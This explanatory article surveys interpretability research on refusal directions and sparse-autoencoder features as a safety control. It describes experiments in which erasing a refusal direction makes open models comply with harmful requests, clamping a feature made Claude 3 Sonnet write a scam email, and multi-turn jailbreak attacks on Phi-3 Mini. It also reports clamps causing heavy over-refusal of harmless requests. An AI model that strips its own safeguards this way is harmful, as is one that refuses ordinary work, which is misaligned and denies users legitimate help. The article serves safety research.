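# Refusal features in language models as a safety control

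## What is a refusal feature, and how is one found?

A refusal feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity. Increasing the activity along that direction makes the model more likely to decline a request. Researchers can locate such a direction and turn it up or down while the model runs, without retraining the model or changing the user's prompt. This makes refusal features look useful as a safety control, but an experiment with the same technique gives a reason for doubt. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) forced a different feature to a high value inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote a scam email that its training normally leads it to decline.

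### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and this list passes through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer for a given token is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind every model discussed here, a layer does not replace the list. It reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. Writing x for a token's activation at the start of a layer, the layer does two additions:

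x_mid = x + attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Every later layer reads from this stream, so anything an engineer adds to it at layer 15 can affect all the layers that follow. Changing activations in this way to alter the model's behavior is called steering.

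A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training in following instructions and, in the part known as harmlessness training, declining harmful ones. Some developers now aim for more than a choice between complying and refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a method, introduced with GPT-5, that focuses on the safety of the model's output. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a party or building a bomb. A refusal feature is poorly suited to such a question, because the best reply may be a partial one.

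We might expect refusing to correspond to a direction because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts are directions in the space of a model's activations. An activation of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the further it lies along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which score high on directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness" and so end up near one another.

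The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that models represent every feature as a linear direction, and a weak form, that they represent some features this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples to the strong form, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A refusal direction can exist if only the weak form is true, and the survey lists refusal among the concepts for which researchers have found a linear direction. But Lee and colleagues argue that any such claim holds only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Finding a refusal feature in one model is therefore not evidence about where to look in another, or about whether the other has a feature that behaves as well.

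Superposition is a further complication. A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, and it appears to do this by letting their directions overlap instead of keeping them all at right angles, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains. Pushing activations along one direction therefore also pushes them slightly along the directions that overlap with it.

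### The difference in means

The simplest way to find a refusal feature is to compare two averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations. At one layer and one token position, the calculation is

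r = (mean activation over harmful prompts) − (mean activation over harmless prompts)

The choice of position matters. A chat model wraps each user message in a fixed template, and a few template tokens stand between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues measured there, where the model has processed the whole request and has not yet begun to answer. They computed a candidate r for each of these tokens at each layer, which for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would mean 160 candidates. Then they tried the candidates on held-out prompts, 32 of each kind, looking for one that caused refusals of harmless requests when they added it, stopped refusals of harmful requests when they removed it, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. The winner is the refusal direction. (Whether a single direction really accounts for refusal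 is disputed.)

Steering with it takes one line:

x' = x + a·r

Here a sets the strength of the change. Arditi and colleagues used a = 1 and applied the change at every token, in the layer the direction came from. Google's Gemma 7B then refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

A toy example with two numbers per activation shows what adding r does. Suppose the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless ones average (1, 1), so r, the difference between them, is (2, 0). Adding r with a = 1 to a harmless prompt at (0.8, 1.4) moves it to (2.8, 1.4). It is now as close to the harmful average as it was to the harmless one, and its second number is unchanged. If the second number represented the topic, we would expect the model to keep talking about yoga while refusing to help with it, as Gemma did.

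In real activations, the subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which may include more than harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are also longer or more often phrased as commands, r will also reflect length and phrasing. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general risk of deriving directions from a limited set of contrasting examples.

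### The sparse autoencoder

The second method starts without any labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a very large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b'

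ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. W, b and b' are parameters that the SAE learns, and so are the d's, which are the feature directions. There are many more of them than there are numbers in x. If each d has length one, the training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises many or large strengths, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Variants enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the k largest strengths.

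An SAE's reconstruction always misses part of the activation. This missing part is the reconstruction residual, e = x − x̂. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the residual. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

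Clamping is steering with one of these features. The engineer fixes its strength at a chosen value c, whatever the input, and leaves the other strengths alone. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, set this out formally, and they add the residual back afterwards so that the model does not lose the part the SAE missed. With the residual restored, the other terms cancel and the whole operation comes down to

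x' = x + (c − zᵢ)·dᵢ

So clamping is also a way of adding a direction. The difference is that the amount depends on how active the feature already was.

In the toy case, let the feature direction be d = (1, 0), and suppose the feature's value is 0.5 on the harmless prompt at (0.8, 1.4). Clamping it to 10 moves the activation by 9.5, to (10.3, 1.4). The harmful and harmless averages are only 2 apart, so the clamp moves the prompt nearly five times that distance, far beyond the harmful average. A harmful prompt on which the feature's value was already 9 would move by only 1.

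If we tilt the direction slightly, to (0.8, 0.6), which also has length one, the same clamp moves the prompt to (8.4, 7.1). The second number, which was unrelated to refusal, rises from 1.4 to 7.1. Real feature directions overlap, so we should expect some unintended change like this, and it grows in proportion to the size of the clamp.

Clamp values cannot be compared directly between studies that use different scales. Templeton and colleagues give theirs as multiples of the highest strength a feature reached on ordinary text, and mostly stayed between −10 and 10 times that maximum. They usually had to go outside the observed range to get an interesting effect, but at around 100 times the maximum the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating a single token endlessly. O'Brien and colleagues set the raw strength, and found that the output mostly began to change at values above 10.

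### Picking the refusal feature out of the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands or millions of unlabeled features. The easiest way to look for refusal features is to see which ones fire while the model refuses a request. O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, how to make a firebomb and recorded the features that fired during its refusal. They collected 52 of the SAE's 24,576 features, each of which fired on at least two tokens.

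Firing during a refusal is weak evidence that a feature is a refusal feature. One feature found in this search concerned philosophy, and when O'Brien and colleagues amplified it, Phi-3 Mini brought Western philosophy into answers on unrelated subjects. Comparing firing rates is a better filter. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each feature by how often it fires on harmful prompts that the model refused, minus how often it fires on harmless prompts that the model answered, so a feature that is always on scores near zero.

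Attribution gets closer to cause. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible next token a score, its logit. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a request for help making an illegal drug, with a reply that had got as far as "I", and asked which features pushed the model towards "cannot" as the next word. The estimate for feature i is

attributionᵢ = zᵢ·(g·dᵢ)

where g is the gradient, that is, the rate at which the logit of "cannot", relative to some baseline word, changes as each number in the activation changes. The product approximates how much the preference for "cannot" would drop if the feature were off. On two other prompts, where Templeton and colleagues also switched features off one at a time to measure the true effect, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with that effect. Plain feature strength managed 0.12.

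The top feature for "cannot" was active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. It seems more like a harmfulness feature, which detects that a request is harmful, than a feature that produces the refusal itself. Attribution will find either kind, since both contribute to the word. It also measures effects on one word at a time, while a refusal contains many. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that attribution alone did poorly in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They got better results when they first kept the ten features at each layer that pointed most nearly along the refusal direction, found by difference in means, and then ranked those features by attribution.

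The most important test of a candidate feature, however it was found, is to steer the model with it. O'Brien and colleagues clamped each of their 52 features to a value of 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark that mixes safe and unsafe requests across many kinds of harm. Several features raised the refusal rate. Their main experiments used the strongest and most consistent one, feature 22373. Although they found it from a single refusal on one topic, it also raised refusals in other categories.

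The same method still works on newer models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to two small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They also steered with a random feature, a check that the earlier work lacked. On the unsafe prompts of the XSTest benchmark, Qwen3-4B refused 68.5% of the time without steering, 95% with the selected feature and 2.3% with the random one, so the choice of feature matters.

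SAEs are less clearly worth the trouble when the aim is only to steer. When Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven concepts, SAE features steered the model usefully for all seven, while directions found by subtracting averages did so for two. But those averages came from one or two examples on each side, compared with the 128 that Arditi and colleagues used, and Templeton and colleagues say the simpler method may do as well or better with more data. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes growing evidence since then that SAEs often do worse than simple linear methods. SAEs still have the advantage of finding features that nobody thought to look for.

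### What to measure

Studies of refusal steering often report three measures. The first is refusal of harmful requests, the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines. When the prompts are written to get round the model's training, researchers usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The second is over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. XSTest tests for this with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. The third is general accuracy on tasks unrelated to safety. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

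None of these measures is much use alone. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first. A model that steering has made too incoherent to help anybody gets a nearly perfect score too, if the scorer counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal.

Refusals are hard to count accurately. Arditi and colleagues, like many before them, searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method is quick and easy to reproduce, but it can mistake a helpful answer for a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that says sorry to hear about the user's discomfort and then offers advice. A model can also apologise and then do what it was asked. String matching also counts gibberish and unusually worded refusals as compliance, because they contain none of the stock phrases. He and colleagues used string matching for the random-feature result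 above, so the refusal rate of 2.3% could mean that the model had become willing to answer or that it had stopped making sense. They lean towards general disruption, but the score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses string matching to measure over-refusal on the grounds that earlier work had checked it against human judgement on XSTest. It also reports that Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content, usually came out lower on fine-tuned models. This defence of string matching is partly fair, because a needless refusal of a harmless question contains nothing unsafe to detect. But it depends on the model refusing in the standard phrases, and steering might change how a model phrases its refusals.

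The main alternative is to have another language model judge the reply, in which case the result depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a reply that even partially fulfils the request counts as compliance, whatever warnings come with it. O'Brien and colleagues, scoring XSTest, counted partial refusals as full refusals. The same half-helpful answer could therefore count as compliance in one study and refusal in the other, which makes comparisons within a study much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

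### What would make the control reliable

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by stating what a safeguard has to prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. For a refusal feature, reasonable requirements are that turning it up makes the model refuse harmful requests that weren't used to find or tune it, including requests written to defeat it; that the model still answers harmless requests properly and keeps its general accuracy; and that nobody can easily undo it.

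The first requirement is harder to meet than a high refusal rate suggests. The November update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past current safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped about 93% of single attempts would still fail about half the time over ten. The same update describes developers stacking several safeguards so that no single failure is decisive. A refusal feature could therefore be useful as one layer even if it isn't reliable on its own.

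Clamping is done by the software that runs the model and doesn't change the model's parameters, so whoever runs the model can easily remove the clamp. A company that serves its model over the internet can keep the clamp on for every user. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without the clamp.

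## Is refusal governed by one feature or by many?

Clamping one feature is a sensible plan if refusal depends on that feature alone, as it appeared to in 2024. Arditi and colleagues ran two tests on the refusal direction, r, that they had computed for each of their 13 chat models. To test whether refusal needs the direction, they removed the part of the activation along r at every layer and every token, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they largely stopped refusing and wrote unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added r in one layer and gave the models 100 harmless instructions, which the models refused.

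The pattern held in five model families and under both of the fine-tuning approaches their developers had used. Arditi and colleagues also scored each reply with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, which flagged many of the new replies as unsafe, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from counting nonsense as compliance.

These results suggest that refusal is easy to steer or remove, since adding or erasing a single vector was enough. But the experiments don't rule out other directions that would have the same effect.

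### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other refusal directions by optimization rather than by averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step so that adding more of it would make refusal more likely, and erasing it would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. The resulting directions worked about as well as the difference in means or better, and had milder side effects. For example, erasing the difference in means lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, and the new directions reduced that loss by 40% on average.

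They then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. The regions they looked for were cones, which contain every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

where the b's are perpendicular to one another and have length one. If there are two of them, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither number is negative. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is in it and (0.6, −0.8) is not.

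Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. If only one direction mattered, directions perpendicular to it should have had no effect. Five is a generous count, however, because more of the sampled directions had little effect as they added dimensions, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have room for more refusal directions because their activations contain more numbers, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

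Several perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism. If directions v and r are perpendicular, erasing v from an activation doesn't change the amount of r at that layer, but it can change the amount of r at later layers, which compute new values from what is left. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), where the first number is the amount of v and the second is the amount of r, and a later layer adds half of the first number to the second. The result is normally (2, 2). If we erase v beforehand, the activation is (0, 1), the later layer adds nothing, and r stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of dependence in real models, where erasing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

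They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions are representationally independent if erasing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activation and the other direction at any layer. They still found several refusal directions that met this condition, although each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together weakened refusal further, and erasing four or more weakened it more than erasing the difference in means did. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

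This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same sample replies, which they had generated with the help of the difference in means. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The search could also find directions that affect refusal when an engineer manipulates them but that the model never uses. They tested one of the independent directions and found that the wording of a prompt could lower its activation considerably, so that direction does respond to ordinary input.

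### Different reasons for refusing

All of that work concerned harmful requests, but models also decline questions that are too vague to answer, require abilities they lack, or assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including these and several kinds of harmful request. In Gemma 2 9B, two of the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. A few pairs were almost perpendicular.

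Yet steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In a test of Gemma 2 9B on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on that half and at least 93% on the benign half. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for questions that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

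The comparison is crude at these strengths, because all directions that make a model refuse everything look alike. Weaker steering gives a better test. Under it, the directions still followed roughly the same trade-off, although those for vague or impossible requests took effect more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B Chat, which left both refusal rates unchanged at about 50%.

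Erasing the directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed and over-refusal fell towards zero, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories.

A little algebra shows how a set of directions can act as one knob when an engineer adds them and as several when the engineer erases them. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part c and a part of its own:

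r₁ = c + s₁

r₂ = c + s₂

Let c, s₁ and s₂ be perpendicular and have length one. Then r₁ and r₂ each have length √2, their dot product is 1, and their cosine similarity is 1/(√2·√2) = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either direction adds the same amount of c, so either can trigger a refusal. But erasing r₁ from an activation that contains r₂ leaves

r₂ − ½r₁ = ½c + s₂ − ½s₁

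and half of the shared part is still there.

The evidence from SAEs fits the general picture, though real features won't be this tidy. Joad and colleagues ranked the SAE features for each category and found a small core that recurred across categories, along with a long tail of features for particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers. When they rebuilt each direction from its highest-ranked refusal features, the rebuilt version typically had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original.

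They also computed one direction from prompts drawn from all 11 categories. Erasing it stopped about 70 to 87% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, depending on the model, while erasing most of the single-category directions stopped less than a quarter. We would expect this if averaging over categories cancels most of the category-specific parts of the directions and keeps the shared part. We should treat the exact figures with some caution, because erasing the main safety direction stopped only 2 to 14% of refusals on the same mixed set, which is hard to reconcile with its large effect on safety refusals elsewhere in the paper.

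Some of the difference between the 11 directions may come from the subjects of the prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and phrasing. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and another for the number of a real private person, which it shouldn't give out. The other two are close variants that the model can properly answer. Subtracting the answerable version from each refused one gives a direction for "can't know" and a direction for "shouldn't say". At the layer where they aligned best, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in all six models tested (three open chat models and a retrained version of each).

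That is more overlap than Joad and colleagues typically found, and differences in subject probably explain part of the gap. (Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which may have made the result cleaner than it would be on ordinary prompts.) But the two kinds of refusal weren't interchangeable. Son and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above chance. Son and colleagues conclude that a mechanism shared by both kinds first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the grounds.

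### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal direction found by difference in means could represent "this is harmful" as easily as "I will refuse". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

One study measured activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept sat with the other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, the same request sat with the ones the model accepted. The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. *HARC* (2026), a later proposal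 for making safety training more robust, starts from the same two directions at the same positions.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The models answered "No" on harmless prompts. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally didn't.

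The first of these results is convincing, because a direction that merely produced refusals should not have moved the model away from "No", the more refusal-like word. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because a push towards refusing would favour "No" whatever the model's judgement of harm. However, fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged, which also supports the separation.

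Yeo and colleagues collected the most influential SAE features for each of seven categories of harmful request in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Suppressing these common features reduced refusals more than suppressing the features specific to a category, even within that category. They therefore treated the common features as refusal features and the specific ones as harmfulness features, based on how the features behave rather than on an interpretation of what each one means.

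They then suppressed the harmfulness features and measured the refusal features, which are most active at the template tokens after the instruction. Activity in the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. So the harmfulness features drive the refusal features, but about half of the activity remained without them. Either the refusal features have other inputs or the search missed some of the harmfulness features.

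Anthropic's researchers traced a similar sequence in Claude in a 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site. Features for bombs and weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, and these made "I", the first word of the refusal, more likely.

A separate experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives an idea of how concentrated the refusal end of this sequence can be. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so when Haiku answered wrongly, it usually still represented the right answer.

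The cause lies in the model's attention heads, which score earlier tokens and bring forward information from those with the highest scores. Some heads normally bring forward the correct option. When the user had stated a harmful intent, a single refusal feature interacted with harm-detection features to lower the scores, and the heads often brought forward the wrong option instead. Goel and colleagues call the feature "refuse and redirect" because in ordinary text it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing the feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

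Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than refusal is. They present their results as preliminary, and they tested only one model on a narrow task. But the results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do.

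Refusal features are more convenient for an engineer to clamp than harmfulness features because there are fewer of them and they are closer to the behaviour. However, clamping them bypasses the model's assessment of the request. Steering with harmfulness features would work through that assessment, but it would probably take many features. As the Haiku result shows, a refusal feature can also make a model give a wrong answer without visibly refusing, and counting only refusals would miss this effect.

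### Backup features and opening words

Refusal appears to involve many features, even though erasing a single direction has a large effect on it. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest sets of SAE features whose removal would end the refusal of a given harmful request. Across 861 requests, these sets together contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them ended refusal for only 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

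In Llama, 77 of the 110 features were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the share of requests on which refusal failed dropped to 43% in Llama and 12% in Gemma. Removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so the inactive features must switch on once the active ones are gone and keep the refusal going. Researchers call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when somebody cut one off.

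Some features on these lists may have little to do with refusal. According to the automatic descriptions that Prakash and colleagues looked up, most of the features concern programming constructs and punctuation, and only a minority concern harm or violence. Some may serve general functions that refusal needs. But the backup effect doesn't depend on what the features mean.

Redundancy limits what an engineer can achieve by switching a feature off. Switching one on has a different limit, which *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined in Qwen3-1.7B. The paper studied refusals of questions the model couldn't answer, such as ones about events after its training data ended. These refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff", and Kazei found one SAE feature that produces the opening word. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly,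 steering with this feature raised the number of replies set to begin like a refusal from 0 to 30.

Only about a third of those replies were refusals. In the rest, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Kazei got about the same share by forcing the reply to start with the opening words, without changing the activations. The feature controlled the opening, and ordinary text prediction produced what followed. Kazei links this to earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which may also partly explain why a single direction has so much influence.

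Other features were active during nearly every refusal but had no such effect. One feature associated with apologies was active in 97% of refusals, but steering with it never produced an apology. Two other directions, one from a probe and one from direct optimisation, changed the opening word as the SAE feature did, although the angles between the three directions ranged from 50 to 81 degrees. This repeats on a small scale what Wollschläger and colleagues found for harmful requests.

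Kazei's results may not carry over fully to harmful requests. Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal share much of their direction in larger models, but Kazei didn't test the overlap. The share of openings that became refusals also varied by model. In Gemma 2 2B, it reached 87% with very strong steering, and at moderate strengths 30 to 40% of the wrong answers turned into refusals.

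Clamping one feature therefore gives only partial control over refusal. The model can start a refusal without finishing it. Other features also contribute to refusal, and a prompt can still lower them, so the model may go back to complying while the clamped feature stays high. A cautious engineer would clamp several features from the shared core and read the complete replies, not just their first words.

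### Models that reason before answering

Everything so far concerns models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often a long one, which changes where refusal appears. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that when such a model begins its reasoning, its deepest layers favor words like "Okay" over typical refusal openings such as "Sorry", even when the model later refuses. A feature chosen for its effect on "I" or "cannot" would then act on an opening the model no longer uses.

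The outcome may nevertheless be settled early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that in moderately sized open reasoning models, activations at the very start of the reasoning predict well whether the model will refuse. Passages that look like careful deliberation about safety had little influence on the outcome.

The model's written reasoning still affects how well steering works. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model, had refused. Steering against the refusal direction reversed 39 to 43% of the refusals when the model's original reasoning was kept, 70% when there was no reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. With steering switched off again, the reasoning written under steering still reversed 48% of the refusals.

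So refusal in this model depends partly on the activations and partly on the text. The original reasoning contains arguments for refusing, and the model still processes that text after an engineer changes its activations. If the reasoning mostly carries forward a decision already present in the early activations, this is consistent with the finding that deliberation has little influence.

Searching for stock phrases was also an unreliable way to detect this model's refusals. It identified only 36% of them in a check against human labels, so Yang and colleagues used a safety classifier to score the replies.

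A clamp on a reasoning model would therefore have to stay on while the model reasons, not only when it begins its answer. Yang and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and only tried to turn refusal off. If the effect is symmetrical, reasoning that already leans towards complying would also weaken a push towards refusal, and a clamp applied after the reasoning would often be too late.

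## Does turning the refusal feature up make a model safer?

O'Brien and colleagues found that turning up feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse many more harmful requests, but also refuse many more harmless ones and do much worse at school maths. Their study measured all three effects, so it is the most direct evidence on whether a refusal clamp is worth having.

They trained their SAE on activations after the model's sixth layer, using about two billion tokens of mostly web text, with some chat logs and attempted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They chose this layer from the six they tried because the SAE reconstructed activations far better there. They clamped feature 22373 at 10 or 12 on every input, harmful or not. They regarded 10 as a balance between safety and usefulness, and 12 as a setting for developers who put safety first.

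For the multi-turn attacks, GPT-4o held conversations of up to ten turns with Phi-3 Mini, moving from innocent questions towards one of five harmful goals, such as malware or an extremist manifesto. O'Brien and colleagues ran 90 to 110 conversations for each goal. They also tested the unsteered model with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message) telling it to consider safety before responding.

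| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% | 69.50% |
| Multi-turn attack success rate | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% | 29.36% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% | 18.10% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.60% | 36.40% | 45.60% | 55.20% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 68.00% |
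| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 83.50% |

Turning the refusal feature up improves safety substantially. Many of Wild Guard's unsafe prompts hide a harmful request inside a role play or a hypothetical scenario, and clamping the feature stopped most of those that had got past the model's own training.

But the clamp mostly made Phi-3 Mini more likely to refuse any prompt, and did not make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Without steering, the model refused unsafe prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. The gap fell to 50 points with the clamp at 10 and to 28 points with it at 12.

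That is a serious drawback if most requests are harmless. If a service receives 10,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful, then at the Wild Guard rates the unsteered model refuses 58 of the harmful requests and 597 of the harmless ones. With the clamp at 10, it refuses 91 harmful requests and 4,022 harmless ones, or about 106 extra needless refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. The true ratio would probably be lower, because Wild Guard's safe prompts include some that resemble jailbreaks, but it would have to be much lower before a developer could accept it.

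The system prompt did about as well against multi-turn attacks as the stronger clamp (the three-point difference over some 500 conversations could easily be chance) and left accuracy almost unchanged. But it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts more than either clamp did, and it was much weaker on Wild Guard's unsafe prompts.

The results also differed widely between goals, which the averages don't show. Attacks aimed at malware succeeded 8% of the time with the system prompt, compared with 40% under the stronger clamp. The system prompt didn't help against requests for firebomb instructions, where 97% of attacks succeeded, compared with 45% under the clamp. The prompt and the clamp seem to fail on different goals, so a developer might do better using both than either alone.

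### Where the lost accuracy comes from

Over-refusal doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, even though a refused exam question counts as a wrong answer. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the three accuracy benchmarks and found none. Scores fell in every broad category of MMLU, in maths as well as in subjects like law where a question might sound dangerous. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, and with the clamp at 12 the model lost three quarters of its lead over guessing.

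In Goel and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a refusal feature made the model pick wrong options while it still represented the right ones. The same effect might explain the harm a permanent clamp does to Phi-3 Mini. If so, the harm would be specific to refusal features.

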